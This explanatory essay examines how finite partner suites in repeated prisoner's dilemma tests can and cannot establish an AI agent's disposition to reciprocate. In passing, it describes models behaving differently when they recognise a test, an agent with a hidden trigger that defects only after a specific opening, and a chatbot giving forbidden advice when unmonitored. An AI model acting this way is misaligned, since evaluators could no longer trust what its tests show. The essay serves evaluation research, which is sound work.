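# What tests against a finite set of partners can show about an AI agent's reciprocity

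## How is an agent's reciprocity tested against a set of partners?

An agent reciprocates when it cooperates with partners who have cooperated and withholds cooperation from those who have not. Biologists and economists have long studied this pattern in animals and people. Computer scientists now look for it in trained agents, which are programs that learn their behaviour from data or practice instead of following a programmer's rules. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) lists negotiating contracts, procuring supplies and resolving disputes among the jobs that people give to language models, the systems behind chatbots. In such work, an agent that never cooperates misses joint gains, and one that always cooperates is easy to exploit.

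Researchers test whether an agent reciprocates by having it play a simple game against a limited number of other players and recording its moves. These players are called partners, even when they are hostile. The partners and the scoring rule together make up a partner suite. An agent passes if it meets the suite's stated criterion, either against every partner or on average.

### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

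The usual game is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0. A player therefore scores more by defecting, whatever the partner does (5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, 1 instead of 0 against a defector), but if both defect, each scores less than if both had cooperated.

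Players cannot reciprocate in a single round, because neither can respond to the other's move. Over many rounds, a player who defects now can lose the other's cooperation later. Biologists call this mechanism direct reciprocity, and Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, describe it as the reason even selfish players may cooperate.

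An agent has a stronger incentive to cooperate when the game is more likely to continue. Against a partner that copies the agent's previous move, a single defection gains the agent 2 points (5 instead of 3). If the game continues, the agent loses 3 points in the next round, because it has gone back to cooperating while the partner defects in reply. Cooperating therefore earns more when the chance of another round exceeds two thirds. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) told their model that the chance was 70 per cent, which makes the expected loss from a defection 2.1 points against a gain of 2. Cooperating is then narrowly the best response to the copying partner, meaning the behaviour that earns the most against it.

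A known last round also changes the best strategy, because nobody can retaliate against a defection in that round. Over exactly ten rounds, the best response to the copying partner is to cooperate nine times and defect in the tenth, which scores 32 points instead of the 30 from cooperating throughout. If both players foresee this, they have a reason to defect in the ninth round too, and so on back to the first. Game theorists call this argument backward induction. Testers who want to avoid this complication often leave the length of the match open.

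### Policies, histories and learning

A history is the sequence of moves both players have made so far in a match. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next move, or the odds of each move, for every possible history. Reciprocity is a property of the policy, but a tester sees only the moves the policy produces in the histories that come up during the test.

In reinforcement learning, a program starts with a more or less arbitrary policy and plays many matches. Training repeatedly adjusts the policy to make moves that led to more points more likely, with points as the only target. If the training partners answer defection with defection, conditional cooperation can earn the most points, and the agent may learn it. If the partners cooperate regardless, training pushes the agent towards steady defection.

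Developers train language models on large bodies of text and then refine them, partly by reinforcement learning, for work that has little to do with matrix games. To test one, a researcher describes the rules in words, adds the history of play and asks for the next move. The word "cooperate" could steer the answer, so Pal and colleagues label the two options L and R, and Affonso uses randomly chosen letters.

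### Scripted and held-out partners

A scripted partner follows a rule that someone wrote by hand. Five rules recur across the literature, and Tirapongprasert and colleagues use all of them:

- Always-cooperate cooperates in every round.
- Always-defect defects in every round.
- Random cooperates or defects with equal probability, whatever has happened before.
- Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move.
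- Grim trigger cooperates until the other player defects once, then defects for the rest of the match.

Only tit-for-tat and grim trigger react to what the agent does. But Tirapongprasert and colleagues note that grim trigger is indistinguishable from always-cooperate until the agent defects. An agent that never defects therefore cannot tell which of the two it has met.

A held-out partner is one that researchers keep out of the agent's training and use only for testing. In reinforcement learning it is usually another trained agent. Melting Pot, a suite of multi-agent games from Google DeepMind, uses partners of this kind.

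Testers have reasons to use both scripted and held-out partners. With a scripted partner, they know the exact rule, can repeat the match at will, and can say in advance what a reciprocating agent should do in each round. They can also write a partner to produce a particular situation, such as a single lapse followed by good behaviour. But hand-written rules are few and simple, and an agent may do well against them for reasons unrelated to reciprocity. Held-out partners behave in ways that nobody scripted, and they test whether the agent can handle players it has not practised against. However, because nobody wrote down their policies, testers may have trouble deciding whether an agent's defection against one was a fair reply.

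The distinction between training partners and held-out partners is less clear for language models. Published work describes tit-for-tat and grim trigger at length, and Pal and colleagues point out that language models train on that literature. A model that has never played against tit-for-tat may still have been trained on many descriptions of it, so it is hard to call that partner strictly held out.

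### A typical small suite

*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses four scripted partners: tit-for-tat, random, always-cooperate and always-defect. Each match lasts ten rounds with the payoffs above. Four language models play 30 matches in each condition, and the researchers record how often the model cooperates and how many points it earns per round. If the program cannot read a model's answer after one retry, it counts the answer as a defection, so bad formatting could account for a small part of any measured defection. The researchers wanted to know how much a prompt's presentation shifts the results. They set no pass mark, so judging reciprocity from a test like this would require adding one.

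Other suites are larger but similar in kind. Affonso uses 13 scripted strategies for the prisoner's dilemma. *Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) pairs models with partners that play at random and varies the probability that they cooperate. This shows how a model's play changes as its partner becomes more cooperative, but not how it plays against a partner that reacts to its moves.

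### Score criteria and response criteria

A tester can pass or fail an agent on the points it earns (a score criterion) or on how its moves depend on its partner's (a response criterion).

The political scientist Robert Axelrod used a score criterion around 1980, when he invited experts to submit programs for two prisoner's dilemma tournaments and ranked the entries by total points. Tit-for-tat, submitted by the game theorist Anatol Rapoport, won both. It can never outscore the partner it is facing, but it won because it got a varied set of programs to cooperate steadily. Its victory is one reason people associate high scores with reciprocity.

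That association depends heavily on the other players. The table shows the points that four simple policies earn over ten rounds against the partners in Ye and colleagues' suite. The points against the random partner are averages.

| Agent under test | vs always-cooperate | vs always-defect | vs random | vs tit-for-tat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-defect | 50 | 10 | 30 | 14 | 104 |
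| Grim trigger | 30 | 9 | 27 | 30 | 96 |
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 9 | 21.75 | 30 | 90.75 |
| Always-cooperate | 30 | 0 | 15 | 30 | 75 |

Always-defect scores highest. Most of its lead comes from playing always-cooperate, which earns it 5 points a round, and playing the random partner adds to the lead. Tit-for-tat, the tournament champion, comes third of four. Total points are therefore a poor measure of reciprocity here, because the top scorer shows no reciprocity.

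Language models have the same problem. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), an earlier study with the same four partners, Ye, Cao and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 one character description in several layouts. Against always-cooperate, the model earned 2.00 points more per round when the description was in a table than when it was in plain prose. That is the full difference between always defecting and always cooperating against that partner, so the model got the higher score by exploiting it.

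Response criteria avoid this by ignoring points. The simplest version, which Affonso uses, measures how often the agent cooperates after its partner has cooperated and how often it cooperates after its partner has defected. A reciprocating agent cooperates often in the first case and rarely in the second. An overall cooperation rate cannot show this difference, because an agent that cooperates in half of all rounds might be responding to its partner or choosing at random.

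Some tests are more elaborate. Fontana and colleagues score how closely a model's sequence of moves resembles each of several named strategies, and Buscemi, Le, Han and colleagues (2026) train classifiers to recognise the strategy being played. Pal and colleagues use no partners for part of their study. They ask the model for its opening move and for its move after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round, 50 times each, and build a policy from the answers. This covers situations that a match may never reach, but it assumes that the model's move depends only on the previous round.

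### Ten rounds with a partner that defects once

Tit-for-tat and grim trigger show how much a test's result depends on the choice of partners and criterion. Against always-cooperate, both cooperate in all ten rounds and earn 30 points. Against always-defect, both cooperate once, then defect nine times and earn 9. Against tit-for-tat, both cooperate throughout and again earn 30. Since the two policies make the same move in every round, no criterion of either kind can distinguish them with these three partners.

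Tit-for-tat and grim trigger agents act differently only when the agent defected in the previous round and the partner cooperated. Tit-for-tat then returns to cooperation, while grim trigger keeps defecting. That situation never arises with any of the three partners, because always-cooperate and tit-for-tat never give the agent a reason to defect, and always-defect never cooperates.

Now add a partner that defects in round one and cooperates in all nine rounds that follow.

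| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Rounds 3 to 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's move | defect | cooperate | cooperate | |
| Tit-for-tat's move | cooperate | defect | cooperate | |
| Tit-for-tat's points | 0 | 5 | 3 each | 29 |
| Grim trigger's move | cooperate | defect | defect | |
| Grim trigger's points | 0 | 5 | 5 each | 45 |

Tit-for-tat answers the partner's lapse with one defection and then settles into mutual cooperation. Grim trigger defects nine times, though the partner cooperates in each of those rounds, and scores 16 points more than tit-for-tat by doing so. The partner scores 29 points against tit-for-tat and 5 against grim trigger. Grim trigger is the better agent when judged by score, but tit-for-tat is better when judged by how it responds to the partner. The partner cooperates in all eight rounds from round three on, and tit-for-tat cooperates in every one of them while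 grim trigger always defects.

The size of the gap depends on when the partner lapses. If it defects in round five instead, grim trigger earns 37, and if it defects in round nine, both policies earn 29. A random partner also separates the two policies because it mixes cooperation and defection. Grim trigger again scores higher, averaging 27 points to the other policy's 21.75.

Akata, Schulz and colleagues ran this kind of test in *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), with payoffs of 8, 10, 0 and 5 instead of 3, 5, 0 and 1. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, never cooperated again after its partner defected once, but it still scored better overall than the other players in the study.

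Exact tit-for-tat and grim trigger both never cooperate straight after a partner's defection, so an agent's rate of cooperation at that point can't tell them apart. Affonso uses this rate to distinguish "strict reciprocators", which cooperate after 4 to 9 per cent of a partner's defections, from "grudge-holders", which do so after fewer than 3 per cent. Affonso likens the grudge-holders to grim trigger, but a rate near zero also fits tit-for-tat. To distinguish the two policies, the tester has to include a partner that returns to cooperating after defecting, and look at what the agent does then.

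### From a pass to a general claim

Suppose a tester runs an agent against always-cooperate, always-defect and tit-for-tat. To pass, the agent must cooperate after at least nine in ten of its partners' cooperative moves and after at most one in ten of their defections. An agent that plays grim trigger cooperates after all 18 cooperative moves and none of the 9 defections, so it passes and the tester reports that it reciprocates.

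The report is correct as a description of those 27 responses. Readers will usually also take it to mean that the agent would cooperate with other partners who cooperate and withhold cooperation from those who don't, including partners nobody has thought of testing. This step from "it passed" to "it reciprocates in general" is the claim in question. Anyone who relied on the pass to predict how grim trigger would treat a partner with one early lapse and nine cooperative rounds would have got eight of the ten moves wrong, even if we count grim trigger as a very harsh reciprocator.

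## What is a disposition to reciprocate, and how does it differ from a record of reciprocating?

The tester who passed the grim-trigger agent had a record of 27 responses. The claim that the agent reciprocates in general is about what it would do in other matches, most of which will never take place. Philosophers call a property of this kind a disposition, and their usual example is fragility. A wine glass that has stood in a cupboard for twenty years has no record of breaking, but it is fragile because it would break if someone struck it hard enough.

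*Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026) argues that people who test AI systems want to know about dispositions but mostly measure something else. It compares a benchmark score to trying to take the temperature of tea without a theory of heat. A researcher dips eight things into the cup, including tubes of unknown liquid, a piece of chocolate and somebody's hand. Five react, so the researcher reports a temperature of 62.5 per cent. Hotter tea would tend to get a higher figure, but so would the same tea tested with more sensitive objects.

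An average cooperation rate also depends on which partners the tester chooses. Over ten rounds with each of Ye and colleagues' four scripted partners, tit-for-tat cooperates about 66 per cent of the time. If the tester replaces the random partner with a second copy of always-cooperate, the figure rises to 78 per cent, even though the agent is the same.

### Behaviour as a function of context

Voudouris and colleagues instead describe a disposition by how the probability of some behaviour changes with the context. They write this as p(v | π, θ), the probability of behaviour v given the context π and the system's properties θ. Here π stands for the context, although in reinforcement learning it usually stands for a policy. For the glass, v is breaking, π includes the force of the blow, and θ covers the material. For reciprocity, v is cooperating in the next round, π includes what the partner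 has done and the payoff for each move, and θ is whatever in the trained agent makes it respond as it does. A tester can map this function without understanding θ, by keeping the agent fixed and varying the context.

The procedure has four steps. The tester first decides exactly which system to measure, since a bare language model may behave differently from the same model behind a company's instructions and filters. The tester then hypothesizes which features of the context matter, finds a way to measure those features without looking at the agent's results, and varies them systematically, with repeats, while recording the responses. Measuring the features independently prevents circular findings. If a tester defined a provocative partner as one that agents defect against, the finding that agents defect against provocative partners would be true by definition.

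Voudouris and colleagues also distinguish capabilities from propensities. A capability is a disposition that varies with the task's difficulty, as success at addition varies with the number of digits. A propensity varies with incentives. For example, a chatbot's readiness to give forbidden advice may depend on whether the user offers a moral justification or whether somebody seems to be monitoring the conversation.

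Reciprocity is mainly a propensity, but it also requires some capability. An agent that loses track of a long history will respond badly to its partner, even if it is strongly inclined to reciprocate. If its play stops depending on what its partner does in round 200, the tester should check whether it can still report what the partner did in round 199 before concluding anything about its inclinations.

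### A response curve for reciprocity

Three features of the context seem likely to matter: how often the partner defects, how much the agent would gain by defecting, and how much of the match remains.

The table shows the chance that each of three agents cooperates in round ten against a partner that defects at random at some fixed rate. The majority-rule agent cooperates in round one, and afterwards whenever its partner has cooperated in more than half of the rounds so far.

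| Partner's defection rate | Tit-for-tat | Majority rule | Grim trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 90% | over 99% | 39% |
| 20% | 80% | 98% | 13% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | under 1% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

All three agents behave identically with a partner that always cooperates, and also with one that always defects. A straight line between those two results would predict tit-for-tat perfectly, but it would be wrong about grim trigger by 51 percentage points when the partner defects 10 per cent of the time. Adding a partner that defects half the time distinguishes grim trigger from the other two agents, which still produce the same figure as each other. To tell those two apart, the tester needs a defection rate between one half and either extreme, or has to sort the rounds by the partner's latest move. Fontana and colleagues varied how often their random partners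 cooperated, so they tested more rates than most, though they varied only that one dimension.

The second feature is the temptation payoff, the 5 points a player gets for defecting against a cooperator. With a 70 per cent chance of another round, cooperating with a copying partner is narrowly the best response, but only until the temptation payoff passes 5.1. An agent that cares only about its own points therefore cooperates in every round at 5, but at 5.2 it does better by defecting every other round. A tester who never changes the payoffs records perfect cooperation and doesn't learn that a slightly higher temptation payoff would reduce it.

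The third feature is the time remaining. Testers who leave the length of a match open learn nothing about how the agent behaves when it knows the match is about to end.

A small suite samples very little of this space. From round two to round ten, an agent has seen between one and nine past rounds, and its partner may have defected in any number of them. That makes 54 combinations of rounds played and partner defections, ignoring the order of moves. Always-cooperate and always-defect produce 18 of the 54, and tit-for-tat adds none if the agent never defects first. With five possible temptation payoffs, there are 270 combinations, and these three partners still produce only 18 if the suite uses a single payoff.

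Those 18 points are also poorly suited to identifying what causes the agent's behavior. Always-defect defects in every round, so a tester cannot tell whether the agent is responding to the partner's latest move or its whole record of defecting. Unless the tester varied the length of matches, an agent that grows wary with experience would look the same as one that reacts to the approaching end, because more rounds played always means fewer remaining.

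Voudouris and colleagues hope that a well-founded curve would let testers extrapolate to situations they cannot try, as engineers estimate a material's strength without loading it until it breaks. They also concede that there is not yet a mature theory of which features of context matter for AI systems. Without one, a tester has little reason to expect the curve to continue in a straight line rather than drop sharply beyond the tested situations.

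### Masks, mimics and finks

On a natural definition, an agent is disposed to reciprocate if it would reciprocate when given the opportunity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) describes three kinds of counterexample to definitions of this form, and each has a counterpart in tests of reciprocity.

The philosophers Mark Johnston and Alexander Bird considered a fragile glass in protective packing. It would not break if struck, but most people would still call it fragile. The packing masks the glass's disposition to break. Ye and colleagues' rule for unreadable answers can likewise mask a disposition to reciprocate, because it would turn a badly formatted attempt to return a partner's cooperation into a defection.

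David Lewis gives an opposite example, in which a styrofoam dish makes a distinctive sound when struck. A man who hates styrofoam is close enough to hear the sound, and would tear the dish apart if he heard it. The dish would therefore break if struck, but it only mimics fragility.

An agent can mimic reciprocity without responding to its partner's moves. For example, an agent could cooperate in round one and then defect whenever it earned fewer than 3 points in the previous round. With the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs, a player earns 3 or 5 when the partner cooperates and 0 or 1 when the partner defects, so this agent's moves match tit-for-tat's in every possible match, although it responds only to its own payoff. To tell them apart, a tester has to break the link between the partner's move and the agent's payoff, for example by deducting 2 points from the agent after a round of mutual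 cooperation. Tit-for-tat would still cooperate in the next round, while the payoff-based agent would defect even though its partner had cooperated. An agent that behaves well because it recognises the test would also be mimicking reciprocity.

The third case comes from C. B. Martin, who imagined a dead electrical wire attached to a device called an electro-fink. The device senses when a conductor is about to touch the wire and makes the wire live. The wire would therefore conduct if touched, but it is dead until then. A reverse device would make a live wire go dead on contact. Finks depend on the fact that dispositions can change. *Finkish Dispositions* (Lewis, 1997) gives the example of a man who becomes irascible after annoyances and is soothed again by quiet.

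If an agent keeps learning during a test, the test can change the disposition it is meant to measure. An agent with no tendency to reciprocate might acquire one over a long match with tit-for-tat, because the partner's replies reward reciprocating. An agent that began as a reciprocator might learn from a match with always-cooperate that defection goes unpunished.

These examples show why we should specify what has the disposition. *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks* (Handfield and Bird, 2007) describes a pile of uranium large enough to melt down, with a fail-safe mechanism that drops moderating rods into it when radiation rises. The uranium by itself is disposed to melt down, but the installation as a whole is not. By the same reasoning, if a company wraps an always-defecting model in software that replaces each of its moves with the partner's last one, the product reciprocates but the model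 does not. Passing a reciprocity test would be good evidence about the product, but no evidence about how the model would behave without the software.

Handfield and Bird conclude that a thing lacks a disposition if it permanently contains whatever prevents the disposition from showing. On this view, a model that training has left with a lasting tendency to defect when the stakes are high is at most disposed to reciprocate at low stakes. Its developer cannot claim that the model is really reciprocal but that something inside it interferes. A character description in the prompt for a single match could more plausibly mask a disposition, meaning hide it without removing it, because the description is temporary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several philosophers who reject the argument about internal causes, but the conclusion seems a sensible rule for testers, since partners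 have to deal with whatever the agent permanently contains.

David Manley and Ryan Wasserman proposed a different repair, on which an object has a disposition if it would respond in the characteristic way in a suitable proportion of the relevant cases. This allows for an occasional mask or fink and lets dispositions come in degrees. But the cases are hard to count, because there are infinitely many and some should presumably weigh more than others. A tester who reports that an agent responded appropriately 95 per cent of the time faces the same problem, because the figure depends on which rounds the suite happened to produce.

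### Rule, response curve or motive

People who call an agent reciprocal may mean that it follows a rule, has a stable response curve, or has a certain motive. Behaviour is better evidence for some of these claims than for others.

Handfield and Bird discuss a puzzle from the philosopher Saul Kripke. Don means ordinary addition by "plus". Van means a function that matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. If neither has ever been asked to add a number of 57 or more, their answers so far are identical. The difference between them might lie in what they would answer to 68 plus 57, but people also make mistakes, so if Don answers 5, he could be adding badly or following Van's rule correctly.

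The same doubt arises for an agent that copies its partner for 56 rounds and defects in round 57 after the partner cooperated. It may have slipped while following tit-for-tat, or it may have correctly followed a rule that requires copying only through round 56. Repeating the match would show whether the defection is regular, but a regular defection could still be a persistent fault in carrying out tit-for-tat. According to Handfield and Bird, saying that the agent has the tit-for-tat disposition and that something interferes with it requires a reason for treating one of its dispositions as the real one and the others as interference. We have such a reason for a scripted partner, because we can compare its moves with the rule in its code, but a trained agent has no written rule to compare.

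A response curve is easier to establish from behaviour. It does not classify moves as correct or mistaken, and it consists of probabilities that a tester can estimate by repeating the same situation. More repeats make these estimates more precise, but only for the conditions tested. The tester can check whether the curve is stable by running the tests again later.

Motives are harder to identify. An agent might return cooperation because it expects to earn more that way, because it values fairness, or because it wants its partner to do well. Changing the incentives can rule some of these out. If an agent understands that the current round is the last and still cooperates with a partner who has treated it well, it is not simply maximising its own points. It might still be acting out of fairness, concern for the partner, or habit. Further tests, which measure more of the response curve, can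 separate any two motives that lead to different moves in some situation, but no behavioural test can separate motives that lead to the same moves in every situation. The philosopher David Gauthier thought that people can partly see one another's dispositions, which would give them evidence other than a record of moves.

Of the three, only the response curve could be established from behaviour, and only within the range the tester has explored. That may be enough for a partner deciding whether to deal with the agent. The motive matters mainly because it helps predict how the agent would respond outside that range.

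### Measuring component properties instead

Some researchers doubt that further matches of the prisoner's dilemma are the way to learn any of this. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, written by Cecilia Tilli for an organisation that funds research on cooperation between AI systems, gives four reasons:

- Simple games resemble real settings too little for the results to carry over. Complex games are more realistic, but then it is hard to distinguish cooperativeness from general reasoning ability.
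- Language models react strongly to the way a researcher words the game, and they have probably met the classic games in training.
- An agent that is bad at pursuing goals may cooperate out of incompetence, and a tester could mistake this for safe behaviour.
- Models sometimes behave differently when they recognise a test, and a matrix game looks very little like ordinary work.

The evidence for the third point is a study from 2024, and the Cooperative AI Foundation expects the problem to shrink as agents become more strategic. The other three points do not depend on the agents being weak. Ye and colleagues found that a change of layout made a difference of 2 points a round, which directly supports the second point.

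Tilli proposes instead to break cooperative behaviour down into component capabilities and propensities. One line of research would establish how each property affects what happens when agents interact, and another would measure the extent to which particular agents have it. Tilli lists 27 properties from a 2025 workshop. The list does not include reciprocity, but it does include several of its likely components, such as how heavily an agent discounts future rewards, how well it judges whether others are trustworthy, what it assumes about strangers, whether it expects its reputation to matter, and how easily others can exploit it. A tester could measure each with many different tasks, some of which would be harder to recognise as tests than more rounds against tit-for-tat.

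The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities*, a call for research proposals, warns against treating unconditional cooperation as the goal, because few people would deploy an agent that anyone can exploit. It also notes that punitiveness can support cooperation in one context and cause conflict in another. It requests research on whether cooperative propensities survive further training.

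Under this proposal, someone who knows an agent's discount rate, its judgement of character and its assumptions about strangers still needs a theory of how these combine before they can predict how it will respond to a partner's lapse. Tilli acknowledges that a missing or badly defined property could undermine the analysis, and would still use simulated dilemmas to check whether agents with known properties interact as predicted. Each of these properties is also a disposition, so measuring it means sampling another response curve at a limited number of points.

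### Scales for propensities

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical model for measuring propensities. Too much or too little of a propensity can cause failure, whereas models of capability assume that more is always better. For example, an agent might be offered a certain $10, a 50 per cent chance of $30 or a 1 per cent chance of $500. The second option is worth the most on average, but a reckless agent takes the third and a timid one takes the first.

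Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore give each question an ideal band, with a lower limit b₁ and an upper limit b₂. An agent whose propensity is θ succeeds with probability

P = A · σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ)).

Here σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, a sets how sharp the band's edges are, and A scales the peak to 1. The first σ is small when the agent has too little of the propensity, and the second is small when it has too much.

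The propensity model was tested on preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion, and the habit of answering beyond one's knowledge. Twelve language models answered about 250 questions for each, under instructions that pushed them towards one extreme or the other. In most cases the estimated propensity closely tracked the instructions, with correlations of 0.9 or more. Information about propensities also helped to predict which questions the language models would get right on unfamiliar benchmarks. The average gain was 0.019 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and predictions improved for 10 of the 12 models. This small gain is evidence that a propensity measured in one setting can help to predict behaviour in another.

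*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to 28 propensities, including cooperativeness. At −3 on its scale, an agent refuses to pool its power grid with a neighbour's even though refusing destroys its own sector. At +3, it opens a biological laboratory's airlock because a compromised colleague demands it. An agent at 0 cooperates when joint work serves its objective and declines when it does not. So far, Romero and colleagues have checked only whether one language model assigns a question to the band another model wrote it for. For cooperativeness, the two matched exactly on 62 per cent of questions and came within one level on 97 per cent. No AI system has a measured position on the scale yet.

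The battery has no scale for reciprocity, and a score on the cooperativeness scale would not replace one. An agent that judges each offer on its merits and ignores the other party's past could score 0, and so could a careful reciprocator. They differ in how much their cooperation changes when the partner's conduct changes, which a score for the level of cooperation does not measure.

The ideal band might still suit a scale of retaliation. An agent at the low end would forgive everything and invite exploitation, while one at the high end would play grim trigger and lose a good partner over one lapse. Such a scale would need questions that span several rounds, and Romero and colleagues leave stability over successive turns to future work.

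### The case for richer behavioural tests

Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, accept much of this criticism of simple scores but draw a different lesson. They want testers to study whole agents as they interact, in better-designed situations and with closer attention to the sequence of moves, because different processes can produce the same outcome. Two negotiators may win the same discount, one by persuasion and the other by threats, and a tester who records only the discount will rate them equally.

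If two agents get the same value on a metric but differ in the property of interest, the metric does not identify that property. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger are such a pair, because they score equally against always-cooperate. Distinguishing such agents requires another measurement, taken from their actions, that differs when the property differs. The partner that defects once and then cooperates provides one, and so does the deduction that exposes the income-watching agent.

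Experience with robots suggests that such tests can be worth the effort. Cherep and colleagues cite work on walking robots in which a simple controller that ignores its sensors was competitive with learned ones on standard benchmarks. When researchers added noise to the sensors, the learned controllers got much worse and the simple one kept working. Cherep and colleagues also ran experiments with shopping agents, in which software altered prices, ratings and other details of web pages and left the rest unchanged. The agents were far more sensitive to every one of these signals than human shoppers were. Both results came from varying the environment as Voudouris and colleagues recommend, though neither concerns reciprocity.

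The disagreement with the Cooperative AI Foundation is partly about what to test first. A tester who starts by measuring components needs to know which ones matter, and one way to find out is to watch whole agents under controlled changes. But richer situations make it hard again to tell a cooperative agent from a clever one. Nobody has yet shown that either approach predicts how an agent will treat a new partner better than a plain record of its past responses does.

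Cherep and colleagues' definition also requires the further measurement to differ for every pair of agents that differ in the property. A partner suite meets that requirement for reciprocity only if no reciprocating agent could ever make the same moves as a non-reciprocating agent in all of the suite's matches.

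## Why can't a finite set of partners settle how an agent will treat the rest?

However many matches tit-for-tat plays against a finite set of partners, another agent could produce the same record and still treat other partners quite differently. One can prove this simply by writing down such an agent.

### A lookalike for every record

In any finite set of matches that tit-for-tat has played, each round starts with a history of the moves so far, which is empty before round one and contains one pair of moves before round two. We can define a second agent, the lookalike, that makes tit-for-tat's move if the current history came up in any of those matches and defects if it didn't.

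Suppose the lookalike had played those matches instead. The empty history is on the list, so the lookalike opens as tit-for-tat did. The partner makes the same first move as before, so the history before round two is also on the list, and the lookalike again makes tit-for-tat's move. The same reasoning applies to every later round of every match, so the two agents produce identical records. (If a partner plays randomly, we assume its coin flips come out as they did in the original record.) A tester cannot tell from the record which agent produced it, and any scoring rule would give both agents the same score.

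The two agents act differently after every unlisted history in which the partner has just cooperated. Such histories always exist, if only because a match can run longer than the longest one in the record. Vaandrager and Melse (2025) make the same argument from length in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*, where they point out that a system may behave as specified for as many inputs as the longest test contains, and differently from then on. Kruger, Junges and Rot (2026) note in *Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning* that for any finite test suite, somebody can construct a wrong machine that passes it.

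For a small suite, the lookalike can be a familiar agent. Suppose the partners are always-cooperate, always-defect and tit-for-tat, for ten rounds each. In those matches the partner either cooperates throughout or defects throughout, so the list holds only 19 histories. The lookalike cooperates as long as its partner has never defected and defects otherwise, which makes it the same as grim trigger for matches of up to ten rounds.

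### How many decisions a match contains

A deterministic agent always makes the same move after the same history. Its past moves follow from its partner's, so a tester can describe any history by listing only the partner's moves. There is one possible list before round one (the empty one), two before round two, four before round three, and 512 before round ten. A ten-round match therefore has 1,023 possible decision points, and a full description of the agent gives its move at each.

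A single match passes through one decision point per round. The first five rounds contain only 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 different points, and twenty partners can reach at most 20 points in each of the last five, so they reach at most 131 in total. The agent could do anything at the other 892 points. This means that 2⁸⁹² different deterministic agents, a number with 269 digits, are consistent with the record.

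Thirty rounds contain about 1.07 billion decision points. Twenty partners can reach at most 531 of them, or roughly one in two million.

For ten rounds, a tester could test every decision the agent might face. The partner's tenth move cannot affect the agent within the match, so 512 matches, one for each sequence of nine partner moves, cover all 1,023 decision points. That is 5,120 rounds, a modest amount of computing. For thirty rounds, the same approach takes 537 million matches. In both cases, the result holds only if the agent is deterministic, and only for the match length, payoffs and wording of the rules tested.

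Random play is a poor substitute for testing every sequence of moves. An agent might play tit-for-tat unless its partner's first L moves form a particular sequence, after which it defects forever. A partner that flips a fair coin each round produces that sequence with probability 2⁻ᴸ. If L is 8, thirty matches against a random partner, the number Ye and colleagues play in each condition, have about an 11 per cent chance of triggering the defection. If L is 20, triggering it takes about a million matches on average, or 12 days at one match per second. If L is 40, it takes about 35,000 years at the same rate.

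Suppose an agent misbehaves when its partner plays a particular opening. Sampling theory can bound how often the agent will misbehave against partners drawn in the same way as the test partners. The bound doesn't apply to a later partner who knows the opening, because that partner can play it every time.

### Five rounds that identify tit-for-tat

A few assumptions about the agent can be enough for a finite set of partners to settle the question. Suppose the agent is deterministic and remembers only the last round. Its opening move and its reply to each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round then describe it completely. These are five binary choices, so only 32 such agents exist.

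Let the partner defect twice, cooperate twice, and do anything in round five. Against tit-for-tat the match goes like this:

| Round | Previous round (agent, partner) | Agent's move | Partner's move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | cooperate | defect |
| 2 | cooperate, defect | defect | defect |
| 3 | defect, defect | defect | cooperate |
| 4 | defect, cooperate | cooperate | cooperate |
| 5 | cooperate, cooperate | cooperate | either |

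Each round reveals one of the five choices, so tit-for-tat is the only one of the 32 agents left after five rounds, the fewest any test could need. The partner's fifth move makes no difference because the agent chooses its own fifth move at the same time.

Under this assumption, one five-round match achieves what twenty ten-round matches could not. That result depends almost entirely on the assumption, which the five rounds don't test. An agent that copies its partner but defects after three cooperative moves in a row would make the same five moves.

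The same partner does not fully identify grim trigger. Grim trigger cooperates in round one and then defects four times, so the tester never learns what it does after mutual cooperation. A second match, with a partner that cooperates from the start, shows what it does then.

However, no partner can reveal all five choices of an agent that plays always-cooperate. The agent never defects, whatever the partner does, so the tester never sees how it behaves after its own defection. Two of the five choices stay hidden, so four different policies look exactly like always-cooperate. After a single accidental defection, one of them would return to cooperating immediately and another would defect for the rest of the match.

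These hidden choices can matter only when the agent's moves don't always reach the game intact. For instance, Ye and colleagues' software counts an unreadable answer as a defection, and the agent then faces a history it would never have entered by choice. A tester can look for this behaviour by flipping a small share of the agent's moves at random, known as adding noise, or by overwriting a particular move and letting the match continue. Pal and colleagues' direct questions about each outcome of the previous round serve the same purpose.

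### Testing finite-state machines

An agent that remembers only one round is a special case of a finite-state machine, a model engineers have used since the 1950s to test circuits, telephone switches and network protocols. The machine is always in one of a finite number of states. Its state determines its output, and each input either moves it to another state or leaves it in the same one.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, an agent's inputs are its partner's moves and its outputs are its own moves. Tit-for-tat has two states. It cooperates in one and defects in the other, and the partner's latest move determines the next state. Grim trigger also has two states, but it never leaves the defecting state once it enters it. The deterministic agents that remember only one round are exactly those that need at most two states, because such an agent only has to carry its own latest move into the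 next round.

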